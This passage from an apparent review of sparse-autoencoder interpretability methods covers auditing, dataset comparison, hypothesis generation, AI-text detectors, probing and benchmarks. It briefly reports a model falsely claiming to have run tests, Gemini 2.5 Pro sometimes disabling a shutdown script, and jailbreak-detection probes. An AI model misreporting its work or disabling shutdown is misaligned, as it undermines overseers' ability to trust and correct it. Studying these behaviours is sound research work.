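Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, relies on written explanations in its section on model internals and doesn't mention SAE features there. An AI investigator used the explanations to study transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, mainly to understand suspicious behaviour rather than to discover it. In one transcript, the model claimed to have tested two strategies for a computer game, although it couldn't run code. Reading the transcript was enough to see that the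 claim was false, but the explanations added evidence that the model had represented the claim as an invention.

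## Helping people understand a collection of data

The features used to audit a model also describe the text it processes. An analyst with thousands of survey answers can run them through a language model and look for features that are common in one group of respondents and rare in another. These features can be useful even if they have no effect on the model's output, as long as they track something in the text. This requirement is easier to meet than the one for debugging. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones.

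### Topic models and the intruding word

Analysts had a similar tool long before SAEs. A *topic model* describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. In one model of New York Times articles, the most likely words in one topic included "play", "film", "movie" and "theater". People used topics like this to summarise and browse large collections. But researchers usually compared topic models by *held-out likelihood*, the probability a model gives the words of documents it hasn't seen. This doesn't measure whether the topics make sense to people.

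In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) directly measured whether people can see what a topic's words have in common, using a test called *word intrusion*. A person sees the five most likely words in a topic, mixed with one word that is unlikely in that topic but common in another, and has to pick the intruder. In the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", almost everyone picks "apple". If the five words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and are right one time in six. In one topic, the model grouped "taxis" with "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican", and seven of the eight people who saw it chose "taxis" instead of the real intruder.

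In a second test, *topic intrusion*, people saw the title and opening of a document alongside four topics and picked the topic that didn't belong. The test checks whether the model assigns topics to documents as a person would.

The researchers compared three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model was the best at predicting words in new documents in five of the six combinations of topic number and collection, but it did worst in the tests with people. Across all the models, a better statistical fit tended to go with less readable topics. The test itself may explain part of the correlated model's poor result, because its topics are related and an intruder from a neighbouring topic is hard to spot. Even so, likelihood could not have shown which model was the most readable, and reconstruction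 error has the same limitation for SAEs.

In 2018, Subramanian and colleagues tested sparse word vectors with word intrusion, a task in which people pick out the word that doesn't belong in a group. People found it far more often than with the original dense vectors. Paulo and Belrose later applied the same idea to SAE features.

### From documents to lists of features

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, turn each document into a list of features as follows:

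1. Run the document through a reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record the SAE's features at one layer for every token.
2. Keep each feature's highest value anywhere in the document. The result is one list of 65,536 numbers, however long the document is.
3. For most purposes, replace every positive number with 1, so that the list records only which features are present.
4. Look up the features' labels, which a language model wrote after comparing ten passages that activate the feature with ten that don't.

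The same reader works for text from any source, including other models. An analyst processes each document once and can then reuse the list for any number of questions.

Keeping only the maximum activation per document makes almost every feature seem more common in a collection of longer documents. For example, a feature that fires by chance on one token in a thousand will be present in 18% of documents with 200 tokens and 63% of documents with 1,000. It therefore helps to compare documents of similar length.

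### Comparing collections

Jiang and colleagues compare two collections by taking each feature and subtracting the share of documents that contain it in one collection from the share in the other. They then look at the features with the largest differences. They first tried this on collections with known differences. One test used 500 chatbot answers that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones, and the other used descriptions of films from different genres. GPT-5 scored how well the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for neither.

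The SAE features scored 0.80 for tone and 0.75 for genre. The baseline, in which GPT-5 was given both collections and asked for the main difference in a sentence, scored 0.78 for tone and 0.90 for genre. There is therefore little reason to use an SAE to compare two small collections with one clear difference.

Features did better when there were many collections and no obvious difference between them. The researchers compared the answers of ten leading chatbots to 1,000 prompts, looking for what set Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro apart from the others. A language model turned the top 200 features into at most ten hypotheses per chatbot, and another checked every answer for each proposed property. In both baselines, a language model listed the differences between answers to the same prompt. The researchers then had the model summarise the list in one baseline and grouped similar entries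 into clusters in the other.

The SAE's hypotheses held up more often and described larger differences on average. Its best hypothesis for Gemini 2.5 Pro was that answers open with an eager phrase such as "Of course!", which was 51 percentage points more common in Gemini's answers than in any other chatbot's. The best hypothesis from either baseline, about conversational and appreciative opening remarks, had a gap of only 13 points. The SAE's description is similar but more specific, which made it much better at telling the chatbots apart. For Grok-4, the clustering baseline did as well as the SAE. Both found that Grok-4 tends to end its answers by inviting the user to continue, with a gap of 46 points.

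This comparison took 3.5 million tokens with the SAE, against 25.3 million with summaries and 27.5 million with clusters. The SAE method used fewer tokens because it processes each answer once, whereas the baselines process the answers again for every comparison. In smaller comparisons, with little to reuse, the baselines needed only about twice as many tokens as the SAE. Token counts are only a rough guide to price, because most of the SAE's tokens went through the 70-billion-parameter reader model, while nearly all of the baselines' went through Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap commercial model.

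### Features that occur together

Some biases in a dataset are combinations, such as offensive language that appears mostly alongside mentions of one religion. To find them, Jiang and colleagues measure how much more often two features occur in the same document than chance would predict, using *normalised pointwise mutual information*:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

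Here $P(i)$ is the share of documents with feature *i*, and $P(i,j)$ is the share with both *i* and *j*. The score is 1 if the features always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated, and close to −1 if they almost never occur together.

Suppose that, of 1,000 documents, feature A occurs in 20, feature B in 15 and both in 10. If the features were unrelated, we would expect both to occur in 0.02 × 0.015 × 1,000 = 0.3 documents. They occur together about 33 times as often, so the score is log(33.3)/−log(0.01) = 3.51/4.61, or about 0.76.

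Most high scores are uninteresting because related concepts, such as "dog" and "pet", naturally occur together. The researchers therefore keep only pairs whose labels differ in meaning. Rare features can also score high by chance. Two features that each occur once, in the same document, score a perfect 1, and 61,521 labelled features form about 1.9 billion pairs, so there will be many such coincidences.

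To test the method, the researchers planted patterns in the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. They added Croatian texts full of emojis, baseball rules explained in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic style. As a baseline, a language model read the collection in ten batches of 1,000 texts and listed up to ten correlations in each. The table shows in how many of the ten batches the model reported each pattern, for each share of planted texts.

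| Planted pattern | 0.2% planted | 0.5% planted | 1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic style | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative slant | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The SAE method found pairs of features that matched every pattern. The language model was unreliable, and shuffling the texts could change what it found. But the SAE method's advantage was smaller than these results suggest. At the two higher rates, the language model's lists from all ten batches together included every pattern, among up to 100 suggestions. The SAE's candidates also included irrelevant pairs, and the researchers picked out the right ones by searching the labels for words such as "baseball" and "slang". A user who didn't already know the patterns would have to read through the candidates.

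The method also found a real fault in the data used to train Tulu 3, an open chatbot. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompt tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the answer. The researchers read the examples and found mathematical solutions that ended with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that came from the formatting instructions given to the model that wrote them. They then tested Tulu 3 on new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase, and used it even in answers to programming questions if the question had several parts and involved a named character. The language-model baseline missed this correlation. Counting the most common sentences in the answers might have caught the phrase, but it wouldn't have indicated which prompts trigger it.

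### Grouping and searching documents

People usually group or search documents with a dense *embedding*, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This works well if the user cares about subject matter. A user who cares about something else, such as tone, can't easily remove the subject from a dense embedding, because information about the subject is spread across all the numbers. With SAE features, the user can keep only those whose labels relate to tone.

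Jiang and colleagues grouped 960 synthetic news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. Using the relevant SAE features, they could group the paragraphs by any of the four, whereas dense embeddings grouped them by topic. On 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, dense embeddings again grouped by content, such as problems about money. SAE features grouped the solutions by style of reasoning, such as those that proceed with "first" and "then".

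The groups based on reasoning were new but less distinct than the dense embedding's. When a language model read the descriptions of the three groups and assigned each solution to one, it agreed with the SAE's grouping about 68% of the time, on average across groups, and with the dense embedding's about 78%. The two kinds of embedding were about equally accurate when grouping without a chosen property, so an SAE is worth the extra computation mainly when the user has a particular property in mind.

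To test search, the researchers wrote 30 to 50 queries about properties of the texts in each of six collections. SAE features generally matched or beat dense embeddings, even when a language model had expanded the query for the dense method. They did best on chatbot answers, written reasoning and the Pile, which resemble the conversations used to train the SAE. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", the dense embedding returned a text about a memory fault, while the SAE returned one that kept repeating the same French phrase. Combining the SAE with the strongest dense method worked better than either alone.

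### Properties that predict an outcome

Often the analyst already has an outcome to explain, such as which headlines people click on. Language models can suggest explanations, but only a limited number of headlines fit in a prompt. A classifier trained to predict clicks can use all of them, but its units are hard to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that tries to avoid both problems. It trains an SAE on dense embeddings of the texts, without using the outcome. It then fits a regression with an L1 penalty to select a few features that predict the outcome, and a language model labels only those. To label a feature, the language model compares the texts that activate it most with texts that don't activate it at all (*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified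 Covariates*, 2026). Each label is then a hypothesis, for example that headlines that mention surprise get more clicks.

The analyst wants to know whether the named property predicts clicks, but the regression only shows that the feature does. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how far the two can differ. Let *S*(*Z*) be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts that activate the feature and texts that don't, and let $S(\hat{Z})$ be the same difference for texts with and without the property. Then

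$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}$$

Suppose 65% of headlines that activate a feature do well, compared with 45% of the others, so *S*(*Z*) is 0.20. Suppose also that the feature and the property each occur in 5% of headlines. If the label's precision and recall are both 95%, δ is 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.05, and the success rates of headlines with and without the property must differ by at least about 0.15. If recall is 24%, as for the "drug doses" feature described earlier, δ is 0.80 and the bound no longer guarantees any difference. The property might still predict clicks, but someone would have to test that directly.

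The researchers used HypotheSAEs to explain which headlines get clicks, which party speakers in the US Congress belong to, and how diners rate restaurants. Of the 60 hypotheses it produced, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three baselines. This is good evidence that the method finds more real patterns than its competitors. It was also more than ten times cheaper and faster than recent methods that rely on language models throughout, and cost about as much as a modern topic model. Some of the hypotheses about headlines and speeches were new, although other researchers had already analysed both datasets in detail. An analyst still has to decide which hypotheses are interesting, since some are obvious, such as the one that diners who plan to return give high ratings.

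A true pattern can also mislead if the texts come from different settings. Suppose headlines that ask a question are clicked 3% of the time in the news section and other headlines 2%, while in sport the rates are 9% and 8%. Questions help in both sections. But if 90% of the questions are in news and 90% of the other headlines are in sport, questions average 3.6% overall and other headlines 7.4%, so questions seem to reduce clicks. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* addresses this by taking the section into account when selecting features. This is easy to add to HypotheSAEs, because its selection step can use any statistical model.

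### What people reward in a chatbot

Developers train chatbots partly on preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers. These choices can teach a model things the developers never intended. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs to separate what a dataset can measure from what its annotators prefer. For example, if the answers in each pair never differ in politeness, the choices can't show whether people value it.

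Across seven datasets, a few readable features accounted for most of what the method was meant to explain. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, reported five to ten of these features per dataset, such as whether an answer has several paragraphs with headers.

Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, tended to vote against answers that refused a request, often in favour of toxic ones. They report that relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance. Anyone who already suspected this voting pattern could have found the refusals with a simple text search, so the features were useful mainly for drawing attention to it.

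### How many discoveries are chance

With thousands of features to test, false discoveries can easily outnumber real ones. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, gives the example of an experiment that affects 100 of 10,000 concepts in people's written answers. Testing each concept at the usual 5% significance level would flag 5% of the 9,900 unaffected concepts, or 495. Even if it also flagged all 100 affected ones, 83% of the 595 discoveries would be false.

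The traditional correction limits the chance of even one false discovery, but it is so strict that it would also hide many real ones. Carlson instead limits the chance of *k* or more. With *k* = 10 and a 5% level, the analyst accepts a few false discoveries but has at most a 5% chance of ten or more. He proves that the method works in large samples even when there are far more features than documents and the features are related in unknown ways. This suits the social sciences, where an experiment may have only a few hundred participants.

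Datasets of that size are too small to train an SAE on, so Carlson uses one that somebody else trained on a language model. Its features also existed before the analyst saw the data, so nobody could have shaped them to produce a desired result. He applied the method to three published economics studies, where it reproduced some earlier findings, refined others and added new ones.

The statistical guarantee covers the features but not their labels. A significantly higher rate of feature 2 in the treatment group is a finding about politics only if "mentions of politics" is the right label for that feature. Carlson warns that ready-made labels are usually poor on new kinds of text, so he has a language model write new ones from the analyst's documents and tests them on documents the model hasn't seen.

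### Detectors of AI-written text

Schools and journals use detectors to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and the accused usually can't see why a detector flagged them. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built detectors that can list the readable features that contributed most to each decision. They labelled the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, kept only those whose labels predicted the feature's behaviour with a correlation of at least 0.7, and trained a sparse linear classifier on them.

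The table shows how often each detector scores a random AI-written text above a random human one, in per cent. Guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Texts like the training data | New texts (COLING) | New texts (RAID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma fine-tuned as a detector | 99.8 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| Counts of grammar and punctuation | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Readable features of the fine-tuned Gemma | 99.2 | 82.4 | 92.0 |
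| Readable features of the original Gemma | 96.9 | 95.3 | 94.5 |

The readable detectors did much better than the older interpretable method, and the one based on the original Gemma beat the fine-tuned network on new texts. Sparsity may not be why it beat the fine-tuned network, because that detector also left the language model unchanged. A dense classifier on the original Gemma's activations would have been a fairer comparison.

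Features were most informative about the data when the detectors did suspiciously well. Every detector trained on a collection of academic peer reviews was almost perfect, and the features suggested why. One, for double colons after bold headings, fired on 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. Another, for the word "see" used to direct the reader elsewhere, fired on 42,744 human reviews and 755 AI-written ones. A detector that relies on double colons may fail as soon as someone changes the prompt or the formatting. Dugan and colleagues point out that it is debatable whether such a habit counts as a shortcut, since it could be a reliable sign of a particular model. If the detector is readable, the people who run it can at least see which habits it relies on and decide whether they count as shortcuts.

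To check that the labels described what the detector used, the researchers had a language model rewrite texts to remove one labelled property at a time. The effect on the detector's score agreed fairly well with the feature's estimated importance for peer reviews (rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.81) and less well for general text (0.36 to 0.62). When they gave the language model the full list of features behind each decision, 60–100% of AI-written texts passed as human after three rounds of rewriting, compared with at most 8.7% when they simply asked it to make the text sound more human. This is evidence that the lists are fairly complete, but it also means that explanations meant for auditors can help people pass off AI-written text as human.

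### Who did the reading, and what a wrong label does

People made every judgement in Chang and colleagues' tests, but language models do most of the reading in the newer studies. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, language models wrote the labels, turned features into hypotheses, checked whether the hypotheses were true, and decided which search results were relevant. The studies of headlines and preferences have a firmer basis because the clicks, ratings and votes came from people. But none of these studies compares analysts who have the features with analysts who don't, so they are stronger evidence that the methods find true patterns than that people understand their data better.

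If a feature has the wrong label, people can draw a false conclusion from a real pattern. Suppose researchers show a video to half of a group of 200 people and ask everyone what worries them. Suppose also that a feature is labelled "mentions of politics" but fires only on mentions of elections.

| | Saw the video | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mention elections | 30 | 15 |
| Mention other politics only | 10 | 25 |
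| Mention politics at all | 40 | 40 |

The feature is twice as common among people who saw the video, and the difference is statistically significant. An analyst who trusts the label will report that the video doubled discussion of politics, when it only changed which part of politics people discussed.

Errors of this kind seem to be common. When Dugan and colleagues informally checked some of their labels against exact text patterns, about half were perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. A label that is too broad, such as "stop" for a feature that fires only on "don't stop", can still get a perfect score if the test data contain no counterexamples.

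In the video study, the analyst can avoid the mistake by having someone who hasn't seen the feature's values mark which answers mention politics. The count would be 40 in each group, so the analyst wouldn't draw the false conclusion. If a language model does the marking, a person should check a sample, since the model may misread the answers in the same way as the model that wrote the label. This solution doesn't work for a detector, because the feature itself helps decide the case. If a feature labelled "the word 'potential'" fires only on "potential limitations", an auditor who asks whether the word is fair evidence against a student will be judging a rule that the detector doesn't use.

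## Deciding between sparse features and dense representations

Unlike the analysts who studied headlines and speeches, developers often know beforehand which properties of the text matter. They may want to flag prompts that ask for help with a crime, or make a chatbot flatter its users less. They may not need named features, because they can write labelled examples of what they mean, and a few of these can be enough to find a useful direction in a dense representation.

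### Detecting a named property

The standard dense method is a *linear probe*, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the model's activations to predict whether a text has some property. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared dense probes with SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They used the activations of Gemma 2 9B on the last token of each text. The SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples.

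The researchers measured what a developer would gain by adding SAE probes to five methods that use the dense activations. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen when a method does best on the validation data by luck. If a dense probe scores 0.90 on both sets of data, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation but 0.88 on the test, a developer with both options picks the SAE probe and gets a test score 0.02 lower.

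The researchers expected SAE probes to do better in harder conditions, where a probe with fewer inputs is less able to fit noise. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these conditions. They often did worse than dense probes when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

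Readable features helped repair some of the SAE probes. For example, the probe for detecting the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one for living rooms and one for materials in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by how relevant their labels were, and keeping only the top one raised the score on altered texts by 0.024. But *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the study, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

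### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on two Gemma 2 models. For each of four layers, the researchers took 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE features. GPT-4o mini wrote 72 training texts that contained each concept, and the researchers added 72 that did not. The test texts included difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense.

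One of the simplest methods, *difference in means*, averages the activations over each set of training texts and subtracts:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^{+}|}\sum_{h \in H^{+}} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^{-}|}\sum_{h \in H^{-}} h$$

Here $H^{+}$ contains the activations from texts with the concept and $H^{-}$ those from texts without it. The inner product of $w$ with new activations is a detection score, and adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations steers the model.

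The detection scores below show how often a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
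|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Most of the gap in detection seems to come from the labels. When the researchers chose a feature using the training texts instead of its label, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing nine-tenths of the gap to difference in means. The SAEs therefore often had a good feature for the concept, but choosing by label missed it. This is of little help to a developer, who could use the same 144 texts to compute a difference in means without training an SAE. Counting words did about as well, so the synthetic texts were probably easier to classify than real ones.

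Choosing a better detector did not improve steering. Prompting did best by a wide margin, which Peng and colleagues attribute to language models being trained to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench understated what SAEs can do. When they used labelled data both to select features and to label them, SAEs came close to LoRA. That is a large improvement, but LoRA scored well below prompting, and needing labelled data removes the main convenience of SAEs.

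### What an SAE can lose

Neither the step from the activations *x* to the features *z* nor the step from *z* to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ can add information about a concept *c*. In the notation of information theory, where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another,

$$I(c;\hat{x}) \;\le\; I(c;z) \;\le\; I(c;x)$$

The same point holds for classifiers. Running the encoder and then a classifier for *z* gives a classifier for *x*, so the best classifier for *x* must be at least as good as the best one for *z*.

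The photograph with "water" at 4 and "bird" at 2 shows how an SAE can lose information. Suppose the picture also has a trace of fog, which the SAE represents as feature 4 with a value of 0.5. The activations are now (3.25, 0.75, −1.25, −2.75). An SAE that keeps only two features still returns "water" and "bird", so its reconstruction is (3, 1, −1, −3), which omits the fog. A linear probe with the weights (½, −½, −½, ½) recovers the 0.5 exactly from the original activations.

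This argument concerns the best possible classifier, which a developer with twenty examples won't find. An SAE could still help by making the information easier to learn from. The experiments with scarce data tested this and found no benefit on average.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give lower priority to basic SAE research. The team had looked for a practical task on which SAEs might beat simpler methods. It chose detecting harmful requests, even when users disguise them with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues). The test used jailbreaks that were not in the training data, and the team expected SAE probes to do well on them because a probe with a few meaningful features should pick up fewer accidental patterns.

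The dense linear probe generalized better, scoring 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they scored lower than the dense probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap. To measure how much information the SAEs lost, the team also trained dense probes on SAE reconstructions. These scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower for the new kinds.

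The team said this experiment alone would not have changed its plans, but other groups had found similar results for probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge from models, and few positive results included a clear comparison to baselines. The team argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat baselines. It also acknowledged that "harmful intent" may be too vague for a few features to capture, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly on this task.

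SAEs did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the features that best separated harmless prompts from harmful ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected such differences before training the final probes, so the dense probe also benefited from the SAE. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by reading the texts that most activate a dense probe, which combines the numbers in a dense representation into one score. These texts can be as informative as the top examples for an SAE feature.

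The team later argued in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody has specified, but that a researcher with a clear target should build a dataset for it. The post recommends trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning before anything more complex. It describes an investigation into why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

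The team continued to work on SAEs. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Producing this collection for the whole model family involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, but a developer who uses a published SAE needs almost none of that storage. Anthropic has also continued to develop new kinds of SAE, including one in its *Circuits Updates* (2026).

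### Known and unknown targets

Peng and colleagues reconcile these results by distinguishing tasks where a concept is the input from tasks where it is the output. In detection and steering, the user supplies the concept, and there are many good ways to act on it. In other tasks, the user wants to find out which concept is the answer, such as what makes people click on a headline. The answer can be a familiar concept like "surprise" if the analyst doesn't already know that it predicts clicks. An SAE can help with these tasks because it offers thousands of candidate concepts, while a linear probe needs someone to name a target first.

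The negative half of this claim has exceptions, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They used labelled examples to compute directions for each name and its position. Some SAEs could edit this information about as well as these directions, but only those trained on sentences of this kind.

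The positive half fits the studies of headlines, speeches and chatbot answers, where SAEs found more real patterns than competing methods. It doesn't fit *AuditBench*, where SAE features gave little benefit over chat alone even though the investigator did not know the hidden behaviour. Two differences between the tasks may explain the different results.

One difference is that the headline study could rank features by click rates, whereas the *AuditBench* agent had nothing to show which active features were unusual. OpenAI's researchers could compare their model before and after it was trained on bad advice and grade the effects of steering, and they found features that explained the change. A useful test would be to give the *AuditBench* agent the original model for comparison.

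The other difference is what SAEs are compared against. A linear probe can't propose hypotheses, but a language model can, and it does so well when the evidence fits in a prompt, as GPT-5 did with small sets of texts. In an audit, the agent can keep questioning the model and reading its answers, so features are useful only if they reveal something the answers don't. SAEs have a clearer advantage when there is too much text to read and a computer can test each feature against an outcome.

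### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

The case for SAEs also assumes that a model's individual neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be useful. *Sparse Feature Circuits* supported this assumption by showing SAE features that seemed much clearer than neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons.

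Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, which computes many activations, applies a non-linear function to each one separately, and then mixes the results to produce its output. Earlier work treated the numbers in the mixed output as neurons, but Arora and colleagues used the activations before the mixing. The non-linear function acts on each of these activations separately, which favors their learning separate roles during training.

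The researchers looked for *circuits*, small sets of units that are enough to produce a behaviour. They used the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, on Llama 3.1 8B. To test a circuit *C*, they fixed every other unit at its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

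Here *m* is the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one, *M* is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every unit fixed. If *m* is 4.8 for the circuit, 5 for the whole model and 1 with every unit fixed, the faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95.

Circuits made of activations from before the mixing were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the mixed outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. When the researchers also used a more accurate method to estimate which units matter, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, making neuron circuits as sparse as SAE circuits. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

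This weakens one argument for SAEs, but those 200 neurons may still be polysemantic and hard to read. The result also raises doubt about earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features, including the human ratings and the test on biographies of professors and nurses. If those comparisons used mixed outputs, a better choice of neurons might have narrowed the gap. Repeating the ratings with the activations that Arora and colleagues recommend would show whether it does.

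### Models trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code with most of the weights set to zero, rather than decomposing a finished model. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, starting with a dense model and gradually keeping fewer weights. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

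The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when the rest of the model was fixed at its average values. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the model depended on it.

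The circuit for closing strings has nine connections, few enough to describe completely. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, a later part of the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit led the researchers to a fault in the model. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is above 0.05. A nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.02 after 100, so the model should write only one closing bracket when the list is long. The model did fail on long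 lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Testing long lists could have revealed the same fault, but the researchers predicted it from the mechanism.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. By comparison, refitting a decision layer lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy by about two points. For a fixed model size, sparser weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve both, but the researchers have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the best dense ones. Even on these simple tasks, explaining each circuit by hand took about a day's work, and they chose three that looked easy.

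They also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one by training *bridges*, which translate between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second edit had a weaker effect. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights make sense individually, far more than in dense models. For now, sparse models are more useful for research on how networks compute than for debugging a product.

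### Choosing among SAEs

A developer who decides to use an SAE still has to pick one, and small differences in benchmark scores are a poor basis for choosing. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, the usual set of tests. He scored one SAE five times on each test with different random seeds, so any variation was noise. From the standard deviation *s* of those five scores, he calculated that two single scores must differ by about 3.93*s* before the difference is reliable.

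| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 tasks, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automatic label score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a shortcut (SCR), 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted removal of a concept (TPP), 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the last row, an SAE would have to score almost twice the average before the difference meant anything. A more basic problem with SCR and TPP is that their scores with 500 features fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, SAEs that had recovered the true features better got lower SCR scores when many features were removed. Chanin recommends dropping both SCR and TPP.

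The other tests could distinguish very different SAEs but not similar ones. When Chanin compared four versions of one design, with three training runs each, only seven of 34 measures detected a difference clearly beyond chance. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which Korznikov and colleagues found can be good even when an SAE misses most of the true features.

The most reliable test of feature quality, based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, measures how well features detect known concepts. Dense probes are usually better for that use, and a high score doesn't show that an SAE is good for discovery. None of this affects the main result of *AxBench*, because the gap it found between SAEs and simple methods was far larger than the noise in these tests. But a developer who wants an SAE for discovery should try two or three on a sample of their own data instead of relying on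 a ranking.

### Matching the method to the task

The choice depends on what the developer already knows and whether they have a way to rank features. Most simple methods take only hours to try, so starting with them makes sense even when an SAE seems promising.

| Task | Is the target known? | What to try first | When sparse features repay their cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a named property | Yes | A prompt, or a linear probe on dense activations | When people must be able to inspect the cues behind each decision |
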